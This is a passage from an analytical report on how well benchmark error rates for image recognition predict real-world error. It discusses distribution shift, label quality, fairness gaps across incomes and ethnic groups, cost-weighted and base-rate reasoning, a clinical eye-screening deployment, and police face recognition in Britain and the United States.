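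A report comparing human and machine error should state how uncertain the human score is and any differences between the human and machine tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI tests related to chemical and biological risks, calls for both. It also calls for developers without a human baseline to explain why they lack one and to offer another way to interpret the score. For image recognition, the results should include separate error rates for the classes that matter and count the serious mistakes made by humans and by the system.

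An employer choosing between people and a system should also test people who can see the system's suggestions, since combining the two is often a realistic option. In Volkov and colleagues' experience, people and a language model produced better labels together than either did alone.

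## Whether a benchmark error rate predicts error in use

Anyone who uses a test error to predict the error in use assumes that the test images and the images in use are alike, as if both were drawn at random from the same pool. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) point out in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* that nearly all evaluation in machine learning relies on this assumption. Researchers call a difference between the test images and the images in use a distribution shift. For example, a shop's camera may hang higher than the one that took the test images, or the shop may sell products that didn't exist when the test images were collected.

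### A second ImageNet test set

Recht and colleagues tested the assumption under favourable conditions, by building a new test set as similar as they could to the ImageNet-1k validation set. They took photographs from Flickr with about the same upload dates as the originals, and gave Mechanical Turk workers nearly the original instructions. At least ten workers judged each photograph, and the share who accepted it as an example of its class is its selection frequency. For each class, the team chose ten photographs whose selection frequencies matched those of the original images, then removed mistakes by hand. The resulting test set, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 photographs.

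Every model did worse on the new set. The best model's top-1 error rose from 17.1% to 27.8%, and its top-5 error from about 4% to 10%. AlexNet's top-1 error rose from 43.5% to 56.0%. On a rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set, the best model's error nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%.

Chance can't explain the ImageNet result, because sampling error on 10,000 images is at most about one point either way. Another suspect was overfitting to the old test set, since researchers had spent years choosing designs that scored well on it. In that case, the newest models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. They gained slightly more:

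new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder, although they could not rule out that overfitting had cost every model about the same amount. They also built two easier versions from the same pool of photographs:

| How the team chose the photographs | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
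| Matched to the original set (ImageNetV2) | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% of workers accepted the photograph | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten most accepted photographs in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

By the team's own check, all three versions contain correctly labelled Flickr photographs, but accuracy is 14 points lower on the hardest than on the easiest. A buyer cannot learn from the error rate alone which rule the test's builders used.

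Logan Engstrom and colleagues (2020) traced much of the drop to the matching step. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how many people would accept a photograph. In a pool with many doubtful photographs, some get a good score by luck, so a set matched on measured scores ends up harder than intended. After they corrected for this, about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop they had measured remained unexplained. The correction therefore accounts for most of the drop without a failure in the models, but it also means that an experienced team trying to copy a test set accidentally made it much harder.

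The order of the models hardly changed between the old and new sets. *STAMP* (2026) found a similar pattern on Dollar Street, a collection of household photographs from around the world. The rank correlation between models' accuracy on ImageNet-1k and on Dollar Street was 0.90 (1 would mean the same order). A benchmark therefore predicts which of two systems will make fewer errors much better than it predicts how many either will make.

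### How much of the drop comes from labels

If the new set has more photographs that show several listed objects, models will appear to do worse on it even if they recognize objects equally well. Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, argue that this explains much of the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2. They found several valid classes in about 48% of ImageNetV2 photographs and 16% of those in the original set.

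Across 315 rescored models, accuracy was 6 to 14 points lower on ImageNetV2 than on the original ImageNet when only one label per photograph was accepted. When any valid label counted, the gap shrank to between 0 and 11 points, and for 78 models it was less than one point.

The weakness of this argument is that the two sets of labels come from different annotation projects. Beyer and colleagues labelled the original set and found several classes in far fewer photographs than the 33% the ReImageNet annotators later found. A more thorough search of ImageNetV2 would find more photographs with several classes even if the two sets were alike. When Shankar's team had the same people label a sample from each set, 30.0% of the original photographs and 34.4% of the new ones had several valid classes, a much smaller difference. That experiment counted any valid class as correct, but its best model's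 error still more than doubled on the new photographs. Extra objects therefore explain part of the drop in accuracy, but probably much less than the rescoring suggests.

Wrong labels could account for another part. Volkov and colleagues looked at images on which GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2 gave the same answer. The shared answer was wrong for 4.7% of these images in ImageNet-1k, judged by the corrected ReImageNet labels, and differed from the recorded label for 11.2% in ImageNetV2. If the two models are equally reliable on both sets, the extra 6.4 points come from errors in ImageNetV2's labels, which would mean that at least 436 of its 10,000 photographs are mislabelled.

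That condition is doubtful, because two models can make the same mistake more often when photographs are harder. The ReImageNet labels also accept several answers per photograph while ImageNetV2 accepts one, so some of the 436 may be incomplete rather than wrong. The comparison is good evidence that ImageNetV2 has many faulty labels, but because it uses corrected labels, it doesn't show that ImageNetV2's labels are worse than ImageNet-1k's original ones, about 12% of which are wrong.

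### Odd angles and damaged images

ImageNetV2 contains the kind of photograph people choose to put online, usually with the object upright and in its normal surroundings. To test models without these cues, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues built *ObjectNet* by paying people to photograph objects in their own homes with randomly assigned backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. A photograph might show a chair lying on its side on a bed. The set has 50,000 images in 313 classes, 113 of which are also in ImageNet-1k. On these shared classes, the leading models of 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet-1k.

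The drop combines two problems, recognising an object and working out which object in a cluttered room to name. *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification* reanalysed the images and found that models did better when they saw only the object, but still much worse than on ImageNet-1k.

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, damaged the original photographs in 15 ways, including blur, snow, fog, sensor noise and heavy compression, each at five strengths. Their score, the mean corruption error, is a model's errors as a percentage of AlexNet's for each kind of damage, averaged over the 15 kinds. ResNet-50 scored 76.7, which means that it made about 23% fewer errors than AlexNet, not that it failed on 77% of images. On clean images it made 45% fewer (23.9% against 43.5%), so the damage removed about half of its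 advantage. It kept nearly all of its advantage when only the brightness changed, but very little behind simulated frosted glass.

Damaging existing photographs artificially is easier than collecting new ones. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) examined whether the damaged images can replace new photographs by testing 204 models under 213 conditions. Models that coped well with artificial damage often did little or no better on naturally different images. A supplier's results on blurred pictures are useful to a buyer whose cameras shake, but they are weak evidence of performance in another country or another kind of building.

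### How far newer models have closed the gap

The table compares error rates on ImageNet-1k and ImageNetV2. The last column applies the 2019 formula to each model's ImageNet-1k accuracy to estimate how an older model with the same score would do on ImageNetV2. The figures for ViT-22B, a large Google model from 2023, come from *DINOv3* (2025). Those for CLIP, an OpenAI model from 2021, come from *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026), those for Seed-ViT from the *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), and those in the last two rows from *Perception Encoder* (2025).

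| Model | Trained on ImageNet-1k labels | ImageNet-1k error | ImageNetV2 error | Expected from 2019 formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model of 2019 test | yes | 17.1% | 27.8% | 28.2% |
| ViT-22B | yes (final layer only) | 10.5% | 16.8% | 20.9% |
| CLIP, fine-tuned | yes | 18.7% | 29.4% | 30.0% |
| CLIP, original | no | 31.7% | 38.1% | 44.3% |
| Seed-ViT | no | 16.4% | 22.4% | 27.4% |
| SigLIP 2 | no | 15.0% | 20.2% | 25.9% |
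| Perception Encoder | no | 14.6% | 19.8% | 25.4% |

The gap has roughly halved, from about 11 points to between 5 and 6 for the best models of 2025. The models that match pictures to class names without using ImageNet-1k's labels all score 5 to 6 points higher than the formula predicts. ViT-22B scores 4 points higher, though its accuracy is well outside the range of the models used to derive the formula.

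CLIP is the clearest example of what training on the benchmark does. Fine-tuning, which means further training on ImageNet-1k's photographs and labels, cut its ImageNet-1k error by 13 points and returned it to the trend that earlier models followed between benchmark error and error on other images. Its error on a set of drawings, sculptures and other depictions of the same kinds of object rose from 22.4% to 34.4%. With WiSE-FT, a method that keeps more of the original model, the error was 17.5% on ImageNet-1k and 24.9% on the depictions. A company that adapts a general model to its own test set can also raise the model's error on other images without noticing, unless it tests on those too.

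The odd angles and backgrounds in ObjectNet cause far fewer errors than they did in 2019. On the 113 classes ObjectNet shares with ImageNet-1k, Perception Encoder's error is 11.8%, lower than its error on ImageNet-1k as a whole. The shared classes are easier, though, because they are household objects and include none of the dog breeds that make ImageNet-1k hard. On all 313 ObjectNet classes, its error is 21.0%.

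General-purpose models can still make more errors when a task changes. *AdaLoop* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 24 kinds of visual puzzle and found an error rate of 7.4% on a standard set and 19.4% on a set designed to differ from it. The evaluators did not train the model on either set, so the second may simply be harder. The puzzles involve tasks such as matching shapes and completing jigsaws, so the results are weak evidence about object recognition.

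### How an average hides groups

An error rate can be accurate for all images together and badly wrong for some of the people who use a system. Suppose a system makes 500 errors on 10,000 photographs:

| Photographs | Number | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| From rural homes | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |
| From all other homes | 9,000 | 200 | 2.2% |
| Total | 10,000 | 500 | 5% |

The 5% average matches neither group's error rate, and it depends on the share of images from each group. If the system is used in a region where half of the photographs come from rural homes, its error will be 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 2.2%, or about 16%, although it performs as before on each kind of home. With a 5% average, a group with a 30% error can make up at most a sixth of the images, so the groups whose high error an average hides are usually small.

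*Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) provides the best-known evidence of such gaps in object recognition. It tested five commercial services, from Amazon, Clarifai, Google, IBM and Microsoft, and one publicly available network. The test used 20,455 Dollar Street photographs of 117 kinds of household item, such as soap, spices and toothbrushes. The collection records each home's country and monthly income, adjusted for local prices. People judged whether any of a system's top five answers was right.

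Average accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower on photographs from homes with incomes below $50 a month than on those from homes with incomes above $3,500. It was about 15 points lower on photographs from Somalia and Burkina Faso than on those from the United States. All six systems were less accurate on photographs from poorer homes. The same pattern appeared among the 2,221 photographs from India alone, so differences between countries can't fully explain it.

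Some objects look different. The services mistook bars of soap in a Nepalese home for food, and one labelled them "cheese, bread, cake". Others appear in unfamiliar places, such as toothbrushes in homes without a bathroom. DeVries and colleagues point out that ImageNet and similar collections contain few photographs from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia, and that their builders mostly searched for images in English. A Flickr search for "wedding" in Hindi brings up very different pictures from the same search in English.

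Labels are again part of the problem. Some Dollar Street labels name an object by its use, so a "refrigerator" in a poor home may be a clay pot that keeps food cool, and a system that answers "pot" counts as wrong. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) gives the example of a straw mat labelled "bed". With the original labels, it found that the scores of CLIP models rose with income, but they varied less with income when it added a description of each object's function, such as "object used for sleeping". Whether "pot" is a mistake depends on the use, since it is a good answer for someone searching a photo album but a poor one for a survey that counts how many homes can keep food cold.

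Newer models have not removed the gap. *STAMP*'s 2026 comparison found that better models improved on every income group but gained more points on richer homes. Perception Encoder, one of the strongest models of 2025, had an error rate of 37.7% on a 58-class version of Dollar Street. That is more than twice its ImageNet-1k error rate, though the classes differ and some of the labels have the faults just described.

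### Google's eye-screening system in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, and early treatment prevents much of the harm. In Thailand, nurses photograph patients' retinas and send the pictures to a specialist, whose answer could take up to ten weeks. Google developed a system that reads the photographs immediately. In 2019 Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues reported that it had a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 96% on about 25,000 stored photographs from the national screening programme, compared with 74% and 98% for the programme's human graders. But the test included only photographs good enough to grade.

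Emma Beede and colleagues at Google Health then observed the system in use at 11 clinics and interviewed the nurses for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020). During the first six months, the clinics submitted 1,838 images, and the system rejected 21% of them as too poor to read. Good retinal photographs need wide pupils and therefore a dark room, which most of the clinics didn't have. Nurses were frustrated when the system rejected slightly blurred images that they felt they could read themselves.

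Rejecting doubtful pictures was a sensible precaution that caused problems no accuracy test had measured. Under the study's rules, a patient whose picture was rejected had to see a specialist at another hospital, even without any sign of disease. For some patients that meant a long journey and a day without pay, and some nurses discouraged people from taking part. Other nurses spent time retaking photographs. The system also needed an internet connection to process each image. When one clinic lost its connection for two hours, it screened about 100 patients that day instead of 200.

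Suppose the system had an error rate of 5% on the images it accepted. With 21% rejected, it would give a correct answer for 75% (0.79 × 0.95) of the images that nurses submitted. The 5% error rate would be accurate, but a clinic would need the 75% figure to plan its staffing.

The study didn't measure how often the system misread an accepted image, so it isn't evidence that the diagnoses were bad. The team later changed the rules so that specialists reviewed rejected pictures before sending anyone to hospital. In 2022 Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues reported results for 7,651 patients at nine clinics in the same programme. For disease that threatens sight, the system had a sensitivity of 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for retina specialists who read the photographs. Its specificity was 95.4%, about the same as theirs.

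The system's sensitivity in the clinics was lower than the 97% on stored pictures, but the earlier test also counted milder disease, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of distribution shift alone. About 32% of the patients needed a referral, for reasons including signs of disease, poor eyesight and unreadable pictures. The system kept most of its diagnostic accuracy in the clinics, but the test on stored pictures had not predicted how many pictures would be unusable or how much work they would cause.

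### Estimating error on one's own images

The most direct remedy is to test the system on images from the place where it will work. The sample should come from everything the cameras or users submit, including pictures that staff would normally delete. It should cover different sites, devices, times of day and seasons, because 1,000 photographs from one sunny week only show how the system performs in that week's conditions. A buyer can run the system for a while, recording its answers without letting anyone act on them, and then draw the sample at random from the record.

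As before, the people who label the sample should not know the system's answers, and at least two of them should label each difficult image. They need a rule, written in advance, for what counts as correct in this use, including in cases like the clay pot. The results should include a separate figure for images that the system rejects or fails to process.

A purely random sample may contain too few images from a small group, so it often helps to sample each group separately. Suppose a company identifies spare parts from photographs and labels 300 from each of three sources:

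| Source | Share of all photographs | Errors in 300 | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop counter | 70% | 12 | 4% |
| Customers' phones, by day | 20% | 27 | 9% |
| Customers' phones, at night | 10% | 75 | 25% |

The system made 114 errors on 900 photographs, or 12.7%. This overstates the error rate in use because night photographs make up a third of the sample but only a tenth of real traffic. Weighting each rate by its share of real traffic gives 0.7 × 4% + 0.2 × 9% + 0.1 × 25% = 7.1%. The company should report all three rates next to this average. It can then predict how the average will change if more customers send photographs at night, and it may decide to accept the system only at the counter.

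The groups that matter aren't always known in advance. *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023) describes a way to look for them. Annotators compared each of about 14,000 Dollar Street photographs with three typical pictures of the same class and noted differences in, for example, pose, size, style or how much of the object was hidden. A company could do the same with a few hundred of its own photographs and compare how often each difference occurs among the errors and among the correct answers. If most of the night-time errors involve small, distant parts, asking customers to step closer may help more than a new model. The company would need a fresh sample after that change, as it would after a new camera or a software update, because the images or the system would be different.

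## What an error costs and how common the target is

A company that has measured a system's error on its own images still has to decide whether the error is low enough. That depends on what each kind of mistake costs and on how many chances the system has to make it. For a yes-or-no question, the calculation is:

expected cost per case = base rate × false negative rate × cost of a miss + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate × cost of a false alarm

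The base rate is the share of cases the system sees that contain the target. In the bottling plant described earlier, 10% of the bottles had cracks, and the camera had an error rate of 5% at all three thresholds. At the low threshold, it misses 2% of the cracked bottles and flags 5.3% of the uncracked ones. If a cracked bottle that reaches a customer costs the plant $20 and a discarded uncracked bottle costs it $0.50, the expected cost per bottle is 0.1 × 0.02 × $20 + 0.9 × 0.053 × $0.50, or about 6 cents. The last column of the table swaps the two costs, as might be appropriate for expensive bottles with purely cosmetic cracks.

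| Threshold | Cracked bottles missed | Sound bottles flagged | Cost per 1,000 bottles (miss $20, false alarm $0.50) | Cost per 1,000 bottles (miss $0.50, false alarm $20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50 | 0 | $1,000 | $25 |
| Middle | 20 | 30 | $415 | $610 |
| Low | 2 | 48 | $64 | $961 |
| No camera | 100 | 0 | $2,000 | $50 |

With the first set of costs, the same 5% error rate costs from $64 to $1,000. With the second, the low threshold changes from the best setting to the worst, and two of the three settings are worse than having no camera.

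In systems whose failure can injure people, a miss usually does more harm than a false alarm. In *On the Properness of Incorporating Binary Classification Machine Learning Algorithms*, Gharib, Zoppi and Bondavalli give the example of software that watches for hackers on a car's internal network. A missed attack may give the hacker control of the brakes, while a false alarm mostly makes the car less convenient to use. They add that false alarms can also cause danger indirectly, as when a car brakes hard for no reason.

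### How many extra errors a saving can justify

When a system replaces a person, the plant or shop saves money on each case but may pay for more mistakes. Suppose a person costs h per case and has an error rate of p, a system costs s and has an error rate of m, and every mistake costs C. The system is cheaper overall if s + mC is less than h + pC, which rearranges to:

m − p < (h − s) / C

The system's error rate may therefore exceed the person's by at most the saving per case divided by the cost of a mistake. For a saving of 10 cents per case:

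| Cost of one mistake | Extra error the saving can pay for |
|---|---|
| $1 | 10 percentage points |
| $10 | 1 point |
| $100 | 0.1 points |
| $10,000 | 0.001 points, or one extra mistake in 100,000 cases |

If staff make mistakes in 3% of cases and a system makes them in 8%, saving 10 cents per case justifies the switch only if a mistake costs less than $2.

A company makes better decisions when it applies the rule to each group of images separately. The spare-parts company from the previous section had an average error of 7.1%, made up of 4% at the workshop counter, 9% for customers' daytime photographs and 25% for those taken at night. If staff have a 3% error on every group, the system saves $0.50 per photograph, and sending the wrong part costs $10, then the system is worth using at error rates up to 8%. The average is below that limit, and using the system for every 100 photographs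 saves $50 but adds $41 in the cost of mistakes, a gain of $9. However, only the counter group is below the limit. Using the system for just the 70 counter photographs saves $35 and adds $7 in the cost of mistakes, which raises the gain to $28.

The break-even rule depends on three assumptions that often fail. The first is that someone can measure the saving and the harm in the same unit. The company usually keeps the saving, while the mistake may harm a customer or a stranger, so a company that counts only its own losses will accept too many errors.

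The rule also assumes that a person's mistakes and a system's are equally harmful, although they often differ in kind, as described earlier. If one kind does more harm, the comparison should be between m times the harm from a system's mistake and p times the harm from a person's.

Finally, the rule adds up harm, so it treats 10,000 mistakes of $1 the same as one of $10,000. That is reasonable for refunds, but a company cannot repay a death, and one very large loss can bankrupt it. A defender of the method can answer that refusing to price such harm doesn't avoid the trade-off between money and safety. Road builders, for example, implicitly price lives when they decide how much to spend on crash barriers. This reply is much stronger where everyone shares the risk and the benefit than where one group gains the savings and another suffers the harm.

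### Why rare targets produce mostly false alarms

Suppose 100,000 people walk past a camera, 10 of them are wanted by the police, and the system detects 90% of wanted people. It will find nine of them. The number of false alerts depends on the other 99,990 people:

| False positive rate | False alerts | True alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 5,000 | 9 | 0.2% |
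| 0.1% | about 100 | 9 | 8% |
| 0.01% | about 10 | 9 | 47% |
| 0.0003% | 0.3 on average | 9 | 97% |

A false positive rate of 5% would make the system useless here, because officers would stop more than 500 innocent people for each wanted one. If half of the 100,000 people were wanted, the same rate would give 45,000 true alerts and 2,500 false ones. As a rough guide, most alerts are true only if the false positive rate is lower than the base rate.

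The overall error rate is even more misleading for rare targets than for the bottles. A camera that never raised an alert would have an error rate of 0.01%, about a tenth that of the system that finds nine wanted people at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

### Choosing without exact costs

People can say how likely cancer would have to be before they wanted treatment, even though they often cannot put a number on the harm of a missed cancer or a needless operation. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin built a method on this idea in *Decision curve analysis* (2006).

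Suppose a man would choose a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more, but not if it were lower. At exactly 20%, a biopsy has a 20% chance of finding a cancer and an 80% chance of being needless, and he is undecided. He must therefore regard a missed cancer as four times as bad as a needless biopsy. In general, the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss is t / (1 − t), where t is the threshold probability. The method uses this ratio to subtract false positives from true ones:

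net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

Here n is the number of cases. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* traces the formula to an older measure by Peirce, the average profit per prediction. Peirce multiplied true positives by a profit and false positives by a loss. Dividing by the profit leaves only the ratio of loss to profit, so the formula can be used without knowing either amount.

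In *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008) applied the method to 740 men with a raised result on a prostate blood test, 192 of whom had cancer. They judged that most men's thresholds would lie between 10% and 40%. The table compares their statistical model, which estimated each man's risk, with performing a biopsy on everyone. Performing no biopsies always has a net benefit of zero.

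| Threshold | Needless biopsies as bad as one missed cancer | Net benefit of the model | Net benefit of a biopsy for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 5.7 | 0.159 | 0.129 |
| 25% | 3 | 0.117 | 0.013 |
| 35% | 1.9 | 0.094 | −0.139 |

A net benefit of 0.117 is equivalent to finding 11.7 cancers per 100 men with no unnecessary biopsies. The model has the highest net benefit at all three thresholds, so two doctors who disagree about the harm of a biopsy can still agree to use it.

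The same calculation applies to images. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* used thresholds of 5% to 30% for a program that decides which breast samples need an expert's review. At 5%, a missed cancer counts 19 times as much as a needless review, and at 30% it counts about 2.3 times as much.

Net benefit leaves out the cost of running the test, and it is overstated when a model is evaluated on the data used to build it. In simulations with only 77 men, Vickers and colleagues found an average net benefit of 0.130 at the 25% threshold, which fell to 0.110 after they corrected for this. They recommend the option with the highest net benefit, however small its lead, but accept that doctors may want firmer evidence before abandoning an established practice. The threshold should come from the people who bear the harm. A patient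 deciding whether to have a biopsy faces both the harm of the procedure and the risk of cancer, but a police force setting a threshold for stopping people weighs its own success against other people's inconvenience.

In the example of 100,000 faces, suppose people accept a stop if there is at least a 20% chance that the person is wanted. Four false stops then cancel out one true stop. With a false positive rate of 0.01%, there are 9 true stops and about 10 false ones, so the balance is 9 − 10/4 = 6.5. With a rate of 0.1%, there are about 100 false stops and the balance is 9 − 100/4 = −16, which is worse than having no system.

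### What laboratory tests of face recognition measure

Face recognition software turns each face into a list of numbers and scores how similar two lists are. A passport gate compares a traveller with one photograph. A police search compares a face with a gallery of photographs, and the software reports a candidate if the score reaches a threshold.

NIST, the US standards institute, runs the best-known tests. It measures false positives by searching a gallery for people who aren't in it and counting the searches that return any candidate at or above the threshold. ID Tech Wire's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that one of the leading systems, made by the Japanese company NEC, missed 0.15% of the people who were in the gallery, with a false positive rate of 0.1%. Error has fallen since then. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a vendor, reports that its latest entry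 made over 40% fewer errors than its 2025 entry in a NIST test on visa and border photographs.

Middling systems also do well when they compare only two photographs. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that an algorithm from the company Iris ID ranked no higher than 112th out of more than 350 in any category in a 2026 round of NIST's one-to-one test. It missed only 1.08% of genuine matches at a setting that allows one false match per million comparisons.

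Even at one false match per million comparisons, a street camera with a watchlist of 10,000 people would set off an alert for about 1% of innocent passers-by, because the system compares each face with everyone on the list. Tests of a system called Corsight by Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL) confirm the effect of the list's length. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports one false positive in 57,000 searches of a list of 1,800 images, and one in 5,700 with a list of 18,000. Both rates equal about one false positive per 100 million comparisons. A buyer needs to know the length of the list to interpret a false positive rate for face recognition.

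### Live face recognition on British streets

Some British police forces use cameras that compare passers-by with a watchlist and alert nearby officers. The table gives published counts. The first row comes from the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) and a 2026 briefing by POST, the UK Parliament's science office. The second row comes from the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*, and the third from the campaign group Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026).

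| Deployment | Faces scanned | True alerts | False alerts | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, September 2024 to September 2025 | over 3 million | 2,067 | 10 | 962 |
| Metropolitan Police, fixed cameras in Croydon, October 2025 to March 2026 | over 470,000 | | 1 | over 170 |
| British Transport Police, up to June 2026 | over 330,000 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The Metropolitan Police reports a false alert rate of 0.0003%, or 10 false alerts among 3 million faces. As a share of the 2,077 alerts, those 10 false alerts are 0.5%. That share fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025, according to deployment records cited by the news site South West Londoner.

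The first and third rows show the effect of the base rate. The Met had one false alert per 300,000 faces and the transport police had one per 330,000, though the transport police had only one alert, which is too few to measure a rate. Yet 0.5% of the Met's alerts were false, compared with 100% of the transport police's. At the Met's rate of true alerts, 330,000 faces would have produced about 230. Few people on the watchlist may have passed the station cameras, or the system may have missed those who did.

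*London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the transport police had scanned over 500,000 faces at a cost of £320,000, still with one false match and no arrests directly from the technology. That is about 64 pence per face. The force had already extended the trial until November and added Underground stations to see how the system performs there, according to *BTP expands facial recognition trial to Underground* (Police Professional, 2026).

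These counts exclude wanted people whom the cameras missed. Essex Police, which had reported one false alert in more than 383,000 match attempts, tested for such misses by putting paid actors on its watchlist. Biometric Update reports that the force's Corsight system recognized 50.7% of them, compared with 89% in the NPL's laboratory test.

A miss rate of 50% can be acceptable when the cameras add to ordinary police work, because officers would probably not have noticed the people the cameras miss anyway. It would be unacceptable at a secure door where the cameras had replaced the guard.

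The police have strong figures to support their use of live facial recognition. The Met has made more than 2,100 arrests with the technology since the start of 2024, and more than 1,400 people were charged or cautioned, according to the force's statement *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*. Nearly a quarter of the arrests were for violence against women and girls. Officers review every alert, and no false alert led to an arrest. Of the 10 people in the first row, officers did not stop four and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. Crime in Croydon fell by 10.5% compared with the same period a year earlier, but this comparison cannot show how much of the fall the cameras caused.

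If every true alert counts as a benefit, the Met's net benefit is positive at any threshold below 2,067 / 2,077, or 99.5%. Even someone who thought a false alert was 200 times as bad as a missed opportunity would have to approve. The false alert rate therefore can't resolve the dispute between the police and their critics, who also disagree about what counts as a benefit and about the downsides of the scanning itself.

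*The Met Police’s use of live facial recognition branded “chilling” by campaigners* reprints a comment from Big Brother Watch, which objects that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest. There were 46 arrests per 100 alerts, which is consistent with this. The police reply that watchlists also include offenders who must obey court orders. Officers checked one such man after an alert and found that he was hiding his internet history in breach of an order, and a court sent him to prison.

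The critics also object to treating millions of innocent people as suspects. Net benefit leaves this out because it counts only people who set off an alert. The Met scanned about 3,100 faces for each arrest. If each scan did one penny's worth of harm to privacy, the total harm would be £31 per arrest, but at £1 per scan it would be £3,100. People who disagree widely about how much harm a scan does will reach opposite conclusions from the same accuracy figures.

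The financial cost is also disputed. Garbett (2026) argues in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* that the Met cannot prove its claim of greater public safety without publishing the full cost of deployments, and calls for it to stop using the technology. The objection is fair because officers who wait beside a camera could be doing other work. A court upheld the Met's policy as compatible with human rights law, but that does not show the policy is worth the money.

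The harm from a false alert also varies. Officers held Shaun Thompson, a campaigner against knife crime, for 30 minutes after a false match. They demanded his fingerprints and threatened him with arrest even though he showed them several identity documents, as South West Londoner reports.

### How false alerts fall on different groups

Eight of the Met's 10 false alerts involved Black people. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* quotes the force as saying that the sample is very small and the imbalance is not statistically significant. With so few alerts, the 95% interval for the underlying share is wide, from 44% to 97%. But Black people made up only about 13.5% of London's population in the 2021 census, so chance is a plausible explanation only if their share of the people scanned was more than three times as high. A watchlist with many Black people on it could also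 contribute, because a Black passer-by would then have more similar faces to be mistaken for. In that case the algorithm would not be the only cause, but the false alerts would still fall mainly on one group.

The threshold affects this imbalance. An earlier NPL test of the Met's software found significantly more false positives for Black people at thresholds of 0.56 and 0.58, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*. The Met uses at least 0.6 and typically 0.64, where the NPL found the system balanced.

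The differences are larger in the system British police use to search stored photographs after a crime. Officers submit a picture, for example from a security camera, and the software looks for similar faces among about 19 million photographs taken in custody. Forces run about 25,000 such searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025).

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested this software with pictures of 401 volunteers and a gallery of about 180,000 photographs. With no threshold, the right person came first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. However, a search without a threshold returns candidates even when the person isn't in the gallery. At a threshold of 0.9, the software returned no false candidates but found only 91.9% of the people who were there. At 0.8, the false positive rate differed greatly between groups:

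| Group | False positive rate at 0.8 | People found at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 91% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 98% |
| Black | 5.5% | 87% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the false positive rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. Searches at the same threshold would probably return more false candidates in use, because the test pictures were mostly clear and well posed and the real database is about a hundred times the size of the test gallery.

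In this kind of search, a false match harms someone whose photograph is in the database rather than the unknown person in the submitted picture. The person wrongly matched may become a suspect.

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and raised the threshold, but reversed the decision a month later. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%, and forces complained about losing leads. At 25,000 searches a month, the number with a possible match would fall from 14,000 to 3,500.

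Those figures do not show how many of the lost leads were correct. In the NPL's test, a threshold strict enough to remove every false positive lost only about 8% of the true matches. The much larger drop in practice could mean that most of the lost leads were wrong, or that poor security-camera pictures produce low scores even when the match is correct. Police could have found out by checking how many past leads at each threshold identified the right person.

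The Home Office points out that a trained operator and an investigator must check every candidate. It also says it has bought a new algorithm that shows no significant differences between groups at suitable settings. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Met's face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. Two spokesmen for the Association of Police and Crime Commissioners (APCC), whose members are elected to oversee forces, concluded in a statement that police had used the technology without adequate safeguards. Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but POST links the technology to the wrongful arrest of an Asian man in January 2026.

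### Wrongful arrests in the United States

False matches have led to much greater harm in the United States. Police wrongly jailed a Tennessee grandmother for nearly six months based on a face recognition result, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. She is white, but most known cases of false matches and arrests have involved non-white people. The same article describes a chain of shops whose staff confronted customers after false matches and searched an 11-year-old girl. Federal regulators banned the chain from using face recognition in its shops for five years.

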